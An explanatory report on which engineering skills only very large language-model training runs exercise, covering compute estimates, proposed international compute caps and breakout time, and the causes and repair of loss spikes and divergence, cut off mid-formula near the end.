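# Engineering skills that only very large AI training runs exercise

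## What a very large training run is, and which skills depend on its size

A large language model gets nearly all of its abilities from training, a process that adjusts billions of numbers in the model, a little at a time, until it predicts text well. Leading AI companies train on clusters of accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A training run is one continuous effort to take a model from its starting numbers, or from a saved state, to a finished stage. The largest runs use tens of thousands of accelerators for months.

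Much of the engineering in a training run looks the same at any size. A student with a single accelerator can write a training program, choose its settings and see how it fails. Other work seems to arise only when a run is very large, such as keeping a job running while chips fail, or choosing the data for a model that is too expensive to train twice. A scale-dependent skill is one that an engineer can practise in full only on a very large run or cluster. Some proposals for governing AI would stop large runs by law or treaty, possibly for decades. Engineers would then have no chance to use these skills, and it is unclear how many such skills exist and how long they would last.

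### One step, many times over

Text enters training as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Each training step starts with a batch, a large collection of token sequences. In the forward pass, the model computes a probability for each possible next token at every position in every sequence. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch, so it is higher when the predictions fit the text worse. The backward pass computes the gradient, which describes how quickly, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer then adjusts every parameter by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls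 the size of the adjustment.

The simplest update is w ← w − ηg, where w is a parameter, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, must hold these averages as well as the model.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six open models in unusual detail. For the largest, each training step used a batch of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 33.6 million tokens. The team ran 450,000 steps, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens, and saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps and then stayed there, apart from a second warm-up when the team changed the data partway through.

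On a cluster, engineers give each accelerator or group of accelerators its own share of the batch. Each group computes a gradient from its share, the groups combine their gradients over the network, and every copy of the model receives the same update. In this method, called synchronous training, every accelerator must finish a step before any can begin the next, so they all run at the speed of the slowest, and if one fails, the rest stop. If the model is too big for one accelerator's memory, the engineers must divide the model too.

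Many recent models are harder to divide because they are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 379 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 23.6 billion of them (leaving aside the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back), because in most layers the router picks 8 of 192 experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest model, in which the router picks 6 of 384 experts, so 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The design saves arithmetic but not memory, since the cluster still has to store all the experts.

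### Counting the computation

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. A simple estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to compute how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its parameters. Two plus four is six. The estimate leaves out the comparing of tokens with one another in the model's attention layers, which can grow expensive for long sequences, so it is good to perhaps a few tens of per cent and no better.

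For K2-Horizon's largest model, the calculation is 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, it is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Companies with closed models rarely publish their training compute, but Anthropic has given a rough figure. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure includes the later stages of training, as the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. That ceiling is about ten times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total and nearly fifty times K2-Horizon's. The real gap may be smaller, since Anthropic added that many of its models used considerably less. It may also be larger for the strongest models,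 since "most" may not include them. Either way, the engineers who have published the most detail worked on runs somewhat below the largest, so their experience is an imperfect guide to the largest runs.

The meaning of "the large run" has also changed. Training begins with pre-training, the next-token prediction described above, and continues with post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes successful behaviour more likely. Until about September 2024, most language models used around a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training at least as valuable as extra pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that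 these methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, and judged that GPT-5 very likely took less total training computation than GPT-4.5.

The engineering also differs. During reinforcement learning, many of the accelerators generate attempts largely independently instead of processing a fixed body of text in sync. A team that is expert in one kind of run may not have practised the other. It has also become less clear which computation to count. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote them, and 6ND for K2-Horizon excludes the computation used to produce them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that regulators' formulas often miss this sort of contribution.

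### Four different ways of being large

A run can be large in total FLOP, number of accelerators, model size or duration. These often rise together, but they can differ widely, as they do in the K2-Horizon family. Its 32-billion-parameter model has less than a tenth of the flagship's parameters, yet it used twice the computation because every parameter was active for every token and the team trained it on more tokens. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, was trained for 600,000 pre-training steps, compared with the flagship's 450,000.

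Total FLOP mostly determines a run's cost, and therefore how many attempts a team can afford. A large total exercises the skill of committing to decisions under uncertainty, because the team has to choose the learning rate, batch size and data mixture for a run too expensive to repeat, based on experiments thousands of times smaller.

The number of accelerator chips determines how often something breaks and how much traffic the network must carry. If each chip achieves 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's peak rate of 990 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or about 29 days on 100,000. Both runs use the same number of chip-hours, so they should have roughly the same total number of chip failures. On the bigger cluster, however, failures arrive ten times as often and each one holds up ten times as many chips, so an engineer who had worked only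 on the 290-day run could be unprepared for the 29-day one.

Model size determines how engineers must split the model to fit it into memory, and it affects how stable training is. Engineers could train K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model without splitting individual layers, but they had to split the flagship's layers across the eight accelerators in each server. In a long run, rare faults have time to appear, the team changes the data or code partway through, and the people who made the early decisions may have moved to other work by the end. Engineers could learn a good deal about these problems from a long run on a modest cluster, even though few people would call such a run large.

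### What a limit on computation would forbid

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computation a training run may use or on the size of a cluster. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors would see the code and data, and the runs could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would have no oversight. Post-training, which would include any further training of a model that predates the agreement, would be limited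 to 10²³ FLOP.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters would stay legal, and their owners could keep running existing models on them.

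The 6ND estimate shows where recent open models would fall.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Estimated FLOP | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 | 5.0 | 2.7 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 | 21.9 | 5.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 | 21.9 | 6.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 | 21.9 | 9.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval, near the ban |
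| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 | 15.1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 | 21.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Both flagship runs would therefore be illegal, as would a 32-billion-parameter model, which is not enormous by 2026 standards. The 7B model's later training on roughly 2.2 trillion more tokens brings its total to almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, so its legality would depend on which stages the inspectors counted. A team also couldn't keep in practice by continuing to train another team's old model. After pre-training, the K2 Team trained its flagship on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents and other selected text. That stage alone took about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well over the post-training limit.

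These limits are far stricter than anything AI companies have asked for. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Models above that threshold would be subject to oversight, but none would be prohibited. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used just under 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND estimate.

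Large-run skills might survive under the MIRI draft because the coalition's technical body could authorize exceptions for uses it judges safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. These exceptions could include training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and even a handful of such runs would keep some teams in practice.

### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. For AI, breakout time is how long a party would need to reach a forbidden capability after it left an agreement or began to cheat.

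Scher and colleagues focus mainly on hardware. They concede that keeping AI chips could make breakout dangerously quick, whereas if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that supply them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still propose keeping the chips so that people can continue to use present-day AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to catch a violator in time.

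Lost know-how would add more to breakout time if the chips were kept than if they were gone. By the arithmetic above, a government that seized a declared facility with 100,000 H100s could in principle carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month of computing, but only with working software, a tested layout and people able to keep the job running. If its engineers had not attempted anything similar for ten years, the repairs and false starts might easily take longer than the run. If the chips were gone, the engineers could relearn the skills during the decade of rebuilding, so the loss of skill might add almost nothing.

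The proposals give this little attention. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, but they use the figure to argue that governments could keep track of them. *Plan A*, another proposal for international control, assumes almost the opposite. As backslashN describes it, governments could safely let progress in algorithms become public because chips would be the bottleneck, and governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit that progress. A third plan, *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a stopgap pause in which companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers. The main pitfalls it lists are that companies might stockpile training data beforehand and would continue making their models cheaper to run, but it doesn't list what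 would happen to idle training teams.

There is serious reason to doubt that large-run skills would matter, because they protect an agreement only while dangerous capabilities require large runs. The computation needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen about threefold a year, a figure Scher and colleagues cite in arguing for restrictions on research as well as training. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Anthropic's disclosure led backslashN to worry that unmonitored clusters may already be close to sufficient. A violator who could succeed with a few hundred chips would not need experience running a hundred thousand. The know-how argument therefore depends on the research restrictions holding, at least roughly.

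### Three tests for a scale-dependent skill

Engineers who have worked on very large runs have an interest in believing that their experience is irreplaceable, so it helps to check. The main questions are whether a problem they learned to solve also occurs in small runs, whether someone can simulate it there if it does not, and whether anyone has written the solution into software.

Small runs often reveal only part of a problem. The loss jumped suddenly in all six of K2-Horizon's pre-training runs, including the smallest, but the flagship run needed much more intervention than most of the others. A newcomer with a small budget could therefore see many loss spikes but few that are hard to fix. Small runs can also hide benefits. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements to training help little, or even do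 harm, in small runs but pay off as computation grows. Its example, which uses invented numbers, is a mixture-of-experts design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A team limited to small runs might reasonably reject such a method.

Simulation lets engineers practise more of these skills. An engineer with one server can deliberately kill a process to see whether the job recovers, but can't reproduce a fault that appears only when thousands of chips exchange data at once. Teams can also use small models to test choices for a large one. The K2 Team first planned batches of 67 million tokens for its flagship, close to what DeepSeek had used for an earlier model. To check this choice, the team built models with the flagship's 61 layers but about a tenth of its width. It shrank the batch according to a published scaling rule and compared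 the resulting size with half that size, trying nine learning rates for each. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. The gain was much smaller on text held back from training, and it disappeared at one of the three widths. The team still halved the flagship's batch. That was reasonable, but it relied on the scaling rule holding across a more than thirtyfold difference in batch size, and *K2-Horizon* reports no full-size run with the larger batch for comparison.

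Software is the most promising substitute for experience, because it can outlast the people who wrote it. The K2 Team treats automatic restarts as routine, reserves the word "intervention" for deliberate changes by a person, and has published its training code. A future team could use these tools without having experienced the failures that led to them, if the code still ran on the hardware available then, but it would inherit less of the judgement. The program that monitors the flagship's loss compares it with fixed thresholds, which somebody has to reset if the normal range of the loss shifts. When the same checkpoint fails repeatedly, an engineer decides how far back to go.

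## Why training becomes unstable, and how much small models can show

In a loss spike, the loss jumps within a few training steps and often comes back down by itself. In a divergence, the loss rises more slowly and stays high, and engineers lose the run unless they return to an earlier checkpoint. Either can begin when an update changes the weights too much, or when numbers inside the model grow so large that calculations using them stop working properly. Researchers can now cause several of these failures on purpose in small models, which weakens the case that engineers can learn about instability only from large runs. However, much of the small-scale evidence is about divergence, while published accounts of recent large runs mostly describe spikes.

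### A learning rate too high for the local curvature

The gradient changes as the weights move, and curvature measures how quickly. Take a single weight w with the loss ½λw², which is a valley with its floor at zero and a curvature of λ. The gradient is λw, so the simplest update gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If the curvature is 100 and the learning rate η is 0.01, one step lands exactly on the floor. At 0.019, each step multiplies the weight's offset from the floor by −0.9, so the weight overshoots to the other side but ends slightly closer. At 0.021 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than a hundred times as far from the floor as at the start. The steps diverge when the curvature exceeds 2/η. A real model's curvature differs by direction, and the most sharply curved direction limits how large the learning rate can be.

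Many well-run training jobs do not stay safely below this limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks on their entire dataset at every step and found that the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. Training tends to move into sharper valleys until it crosses the limit, and then the weights swing from side to side until they reach a flatter region. The loss can spike on the way. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley. When Farid trained a small language model at the edge, the curvature in several directions was 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η and the run still did not diverge, so crossing the limit is a poor warning of divergence.

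Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behaviour in language models trained as usual, with random batches and a modern optimizer. They could not calculate the limit directly for models of this size, so they estimated it by simulation. At a saved checkpoint, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation. They corrected the approximation for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because the simulated weights would otherwise grow without bound in those directions at any learning rate. They then simulated further training at a range of learning rates around the real one. Their estimate of the limit was the lowest rate at which the weights still grew without bound.

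The team repeated this at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At many checkpoints, the learning rate used in training was close to the limit. In one example, the simulation was stable at that rate and exploded at 1.2 times the rate. Training moved away from the limit when the learning rate dropped far enough, and with small batches it stayed away from the limit after the early phase. At a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was about a tenth of the rate in use, and the model finished with a higher loss.

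The effect of the learning rate may be visible in much larger runs. In an earlier K2 Team model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), the learning rate fell throughout training, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run. The team held the rate constant for most of the newer models, and in the 32-billion-parameter one only 52 per cent of the spikes came that early. *K2-Horizon* offers the constant rate as a hypothesis for the difference, without a controlled comparison. Cai and colleagues' results fit that explanation, but their largest model had about one two-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters, and they measured how close training was to the limit rather than predicting spikes.

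### Adam's slow memory of past gradients

Engineers usually train language models with an optimizer called Adam, or its close variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for their starting values, which matters only early in training. Dividing by √v gives every weight a step of roughly η, whether its gradients are usually large or small. The setting β₂ determines how far back the average v reaches, about 1,000 steps at 0.999 and about 20 steps at 0.95.

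Suppose the gradient has been steady at 1, so m and v are both 1 and the update is η. The gradient then jumps to 10. With β₁ at 0.9, m becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The new value of v, and therefore the size of the update, depends on β₂.

| | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| New v | 0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 | 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 |
| √v | 1.05 | 2.44 |
| Update compared with normal | 1.9 / 1.05 ≈ 1.8 | 1.9 / 2.44 ≈ 0.8 |

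The squared gradient has risen a hundredfold, but with the longer memory the new value has a weight of only a thousandth in the average. The divisor hardly changes while m nearly doubles, so the step grows. With the shorter memory, the divisor grows more than m does, so Adam takes a slightly smaller step. If the gradient stays at 10, the update at β₂ = 0.999 reaches about 5.2 times its normal size on the seventeenth step, whereas at 0.95 it never exceeds about 1.1 times.

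When this happens to many weights at once, the model takes a long step where the loss has become steep. *Adafactor* (2018) gave an early account of the problem in translation models and stopped the instability by clipping oversized updates. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports the same lag in models trained on images and text. The loss spiked one to eight steps after a jump in a measure of how badly v underestimated the current gradients. Lowering β₂ prevented the spikes.

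The lag and the curvature limit may partly be one problem. When curvature passes the limit, an optimizer with a short memory can quickly shorten its steps, but one with a long memory reacts too slowly, so the weights swing until they reach a flatter region, and the loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tests several values of β₂ on a model with 187 million parameters, but leaves open how to separate the effects of lag and curvature in large models.

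Many teams now routinely use the lower setting. Cai and colleagues set β₂ to 0.95, as did DeepSeek for the minority of V4's weights that it trained with AdamW. The 2026 experiments on rounding and noisy data described below also used 0.95, so an overlong memory is unlikely to be the main reason those models failed.

### Attention and output scores that grow too large

A language model's attention layers combine information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key to get a score called an attention logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into shares that add up to one. Logits of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 per cent. If both logits become ten times larger, the shares are 99.995 and 0.005 per cent, and small changes to the weights barely affect them. The gradient through that part of the layer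 nearly vanishes, so the shares are hard to correct through training. Logits can also grow quickly, because doubling the weights behind both the queries and the keys makes the logits four times as large.

Researchers at Google encountered this failure in an image model with 22 billion parameters. They found a similar problem in the output logits of PaLM, a large Google language model. Output logits are the scores from which a model computes its probabilities for the next token. To study both failures with less compute, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trained small models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They reproduced both failures at the high end of that range. The output logits diverged in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1.

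The fixes used in the large models also worked in the small ones. With QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the model multiplies them, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. The z-loss, a small penalty that increases as the output logits drift, stopped the output failure. Without QK-layernorm, the learning rate at which training failed fell as models grew, which is why a learning rate that works in a small model can make training fail in a large one.

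Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. Every run whose largest attention logit passed about 10,000 had diverged, and they fitted a curve to how that logit grew with model size. The curve implied that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did when they trained one. They used the same approach to find a problem that few people had documented. As models grew, their gradients shrank to about the size of Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸, which made the updates too weak. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek set ε to 10⁻²⁰ for V4.

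A successful forecast is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, and this one cost very little compared with a frontier run. But it covered only the next model size up, and the team deliberately studied slow divergence rather than fast spikes.

### Rounding errors that build up

Most of the arithmetic in training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers widens as the numbers grow, from about 0.008 near 1 to 4 near 600.

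*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why runs tend to fail when the average output logit drifts far from zero. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 0 and 1, for example, give probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent, and so do logits of 600 and 601. But BF16 rounds 600 and 601 to the same number, so the model treats the two tokens as equally likely.

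Adam causes the drift. The output layer's gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, because the predicted and target probabilities each sum to one. Adam then divides each weight's gradient by a measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been, so the updates no longer cancel and the average logit drifts over many steps.

Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at raised learning rates, with QK-layernorm in every run to rule out the attention problem. Some failures came very late. Two models with 404 million parameters had almost the same loss for most of their training, but then the one with the higher learning rate got worse and never recovered. To isolate the role of rounding, the team trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered efficient for that size, and changed only the precision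 of the output layer. The runs that used BF16 for both storage and calculation failed first, and those with the usual mixture of BF16 and 32-bit numbers failed later. With 32-bit numbers throughout the layer, all five runs stayed stable, even though their logits grew too.

The team changed little besides the precision, so this is good evidence of cause and effect. The z-loss also prevented the failures, as did training the output layer with a simpler optimizer that does not rescale each gradient separately. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not fully apply to spikes at normal learning rates in larger models. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that traced another training failure to biased rounding in FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention.

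### Noise in the training data

Engineers often blame a spike on a bad batch of text, and web data contains plenty of text that a model can learn nothing from, such as strings of random characters. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested this by adding random tokens to clean text. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting from 20 random starting points. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps. With clean data, no run diverged at any size.

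Noise did cause divergence. Random tokens drawn from a set of only five were much more harmful than tokens drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and whether the five were common or rare made almost no difference. Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. Widening the models changed the failure rate little. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 per cent of runs with 5 per cent noise. The largest models of DeepSeek-V4, K2-Horizon and Kimi K2 all have 61 layers, so the trend with depth is a concern, but nobody has shown that it continues that far.

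These divergences differed from those caused by a high learning rate. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate on clean data, runs began to diverge in settings where the largest attention logit had passed about 4,000 by step 1,000. With noisy data, failures began at about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000 even when every run failed. The weights also stayed smaller. An engineer could therefore use the logits to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. The thresholds would probably need recalibrating for another setup, since Wortsman and colleagues' figure was 10,000 rather than 4,000. In the 540-million-parameter models, QK-layernorm prevented every divergence, even with 70 per cent noise.

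A team can train a small model several times with the same settings to see whether the result depends on chance. Zhang and colleagues show four runs with the same model and the same proportion of noise, differing only in their random starting point, and two of them failed. A team with only one very large run can't tell whether its settings were sound or it was lucky.

The Allen Institute for AI linked sudden jumps in the gradients of its OLMo 2 models to text with repeated phrases, according to matheart's summary in *Research on Loss Spikes*. But bad text alone can't explain most spikes, and a batch seems to cause one only when the model is already vulnerable. When the PaLM team replayed the batches around a spike from a different checkpoint, the spike did not return. Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered fast spikes in their small models, and new spikes soon followed. *Every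 FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state and concludes that they are hard to eliminate.

### How Kimi K2 avoided spikes

If better design can prevent spikes, a future team may not need anyone with experience of repairing them. The best evidence that it can comes from Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is unrelated to K2-Horizon. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. Moonshot trained it with Muon, an optimizer that helps a model learn more from each token than AdamW does. Muon treats each layer's weights as a single matrix and adjusts them equally in every direction, whereas AdamW's updates concentrate in a few directions.

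Muon could make attention logits grow too large. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest soon passed 1,000, a level at which Moonshot usually saw spikes and occasional divergence. *Kimi K2* (2025) suggests that Muon's updates are more likely to reinforce patterns already present in the weights, and that attention compounds the effect because it multiplies two sets of weights. Moonshot couldn't use QK-layernorm, because its memory-saving form of attention never computes the full keys during inference.

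The company's solution, MuonClip, adds a check after every training step. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately. If the largest logit S in a head is above a threshold τ, MuonClip shrinks only that head's query and key weights, multiplying most of them by √(τ/S). Moonshot set τ to 100, so if S is 400, the factor is ½ for both queries and keys, which brings the logit down to 100.

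Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. This took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, three times the level that Scher and colleagues' draft would ban. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 per cent of the heads needed clipping at least once. After that, every head fell below the threshold and clipping was no longer needed. In a separate test on a model with 3 billion parameters, a much stricter threshold of 30 had almost no effect on the loss, so clipping appears to do little harm to training.

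That run had no spikes, so its engineers neither needed nor got practice in handling them. But this is only one run, and Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without the clipping for comparison. Clipping also addresses only attention logits. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4's weights and still had spikes, which it tied to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. *EnergyCal* (2026) proposes another change to Muon to reduce spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that researchers still considered the problem open more than a year after Kimi K2.

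Moonshot also had to discover the problem, which it did while scaling up a new optimizer. A team that copied Kimi K2's recipe would inherit the solution, but if it changed the optimizer or the form of attention, it might run into a new failure that no existing recipe solves.

### What remains unexplained at large scale

Small runs can reproduce overshooting, a lagging second-moment estimate, growing attention and output logits, rounding failures and divergence from random noise. They use little enough compute to continue under a strict compute cap. The 6ND estimate gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Zhang and colleagues' largest run and about 2.3 × 10²⁰ for each of Chen and colleagues' 404-million-parameter runs. These are all less than a fortieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval. The draft's restrictions on research could still apply to some of this work,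 because methods that stabilize training often make it more efficient too.

Researchers have not shown that the same causes account for most spikes in the largest runs. They usually make small models fail by raising the learning rate or adding far more noise than a careful team would tolerate, whereas a large model can fail at carefully chosen settings. The K2 Team has only hypotheses about its spikes and has not explained why its flagship had extra trouble. DeepSeek found that routing seemed to worsen the extreme values in V4 and developed two effective remedies, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes the reason they work as an open question. Zhang and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models no more sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, but the models they tested had 16 experts per layer, compared with 384 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Faulty chips can also cause spikes, and small clusters rarely have them.

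An engineer could therefore learn nearly all the known causes of instability without working on a large run. It is much harder to learn on a small cluster how to identify the cause when several are possible, the run is too expensive to repeat, and the cause may be one nobody has described yet.

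## Diagnosing and repairing a run while it trains

When the loss jumps in a very large run, engineers have to choose a response before they know the cause. They can wait for the loss to come down, restart from the latest checkpoint, roll back to an earlier one, skip some of the data, lower the learning rate, or change the model. Waiting risks wasting the whole cluster's time on a ruined model, while rolling back discards training that may have been sound. With checkpoints about 250 steps apart, even a simple restart of K2-Horizon's flagship could lose 8.4 billion tokens of training. The flagship's deepest rollback went back 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. That much training took 2 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND estimate, twice the threshold above which Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval for an entire run.

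### When to wait

Many loss spikes need no repair. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes further training of existing language models on 304 billion tokens of text and biological data. The loss spiked several times but recovered within a few steps each time. The team checked for hidden damage by testing checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data, and found almost the same loss.

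Sometimes a team's own change to the run causes a spike. *COPUS* (2026) presents a system that changes the batch size during training. When the batch grew, the learning rate rose with it, and the steps were too large until Adam's average of past squared gradients adjusted. An engineer who knew about the scheduled change could safely leave such a spike alone.

Waiting for the loss to recover can also be a mistake. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss jumped to a higher level and never came back down, although the training program kept running. The jumps happened with several tokenizers, and the team could not trace them to particular data. The team prevented them by moving the model's normalization steps and lowering Adam's β₂.

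Engineers often decide whether to undo a spike by its width. According to *Every FLOP Counts*, narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but wide ones can push a model's test scores close to random guessing. Every wide spike looks narrow at first, so a rule that reacts after three steps will undo many harmless spikes, and one that waits for 200 steps will sometimes let a damaged model keep training.

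### Repairs from 2022, and what became of them

The training loss of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS*, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that seemed to have triggered it.

Meta's engineers had a harder time with OPT-175B, which they trained on 992 GPUs over about two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They looked for a checkpoint after which the values in the model's last layer shrank, and at which the loss scale was still at least 1. The loss scale is a factor by which the training program multiplied the loss, because OPT used a 16-bit number format, FP16, that cannot represent very small gradients. The program cut this factor whenever the results overflowed,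 and the factor tended to crash towards zero when the loss diverged.

They also experimented on the live run. They tightened the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, which helped. They switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software slowed the growth of the values in the last layer. The model was too expensive to train twice, so nobody can say which of these changes were necessary.

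Some of that experience is no longer useful. Recent runs usually use BF16, which covers a far wider range of magnitudes than FP16, so most teams no longer need a loss scale. An engineer who had learned to pick checkpoints by watching the loss scale would need a different indicator.

Skipping data has also lost some of its appeal. Chen and colleagues suspect that it treats a symptom, because new spikes soon followed when they skipped batches in small models. *Every FLOP Counts* describes an automated compromise. When a program detects a spike, it cancels that update and returns the data to the queue at a random later point. If the spike continues, the program temporarily lowers the learning rate. Reusing the data makes sense only if the text is harmless most of the time, which fits the paper's view that a spike needs both a particular batch and a vulnerable optimizer state.

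### The spikes in K2-Horizon

The fullest public record of these decisions comes from *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026. To count spikes in the same way across six models, the K2 Team compared the loss y at each step with its recent history. It took the median m of the losses over a trailing window of 1 per cent of the run. It then measured how far each loss in the window lay from the running median, and took the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The score is

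z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

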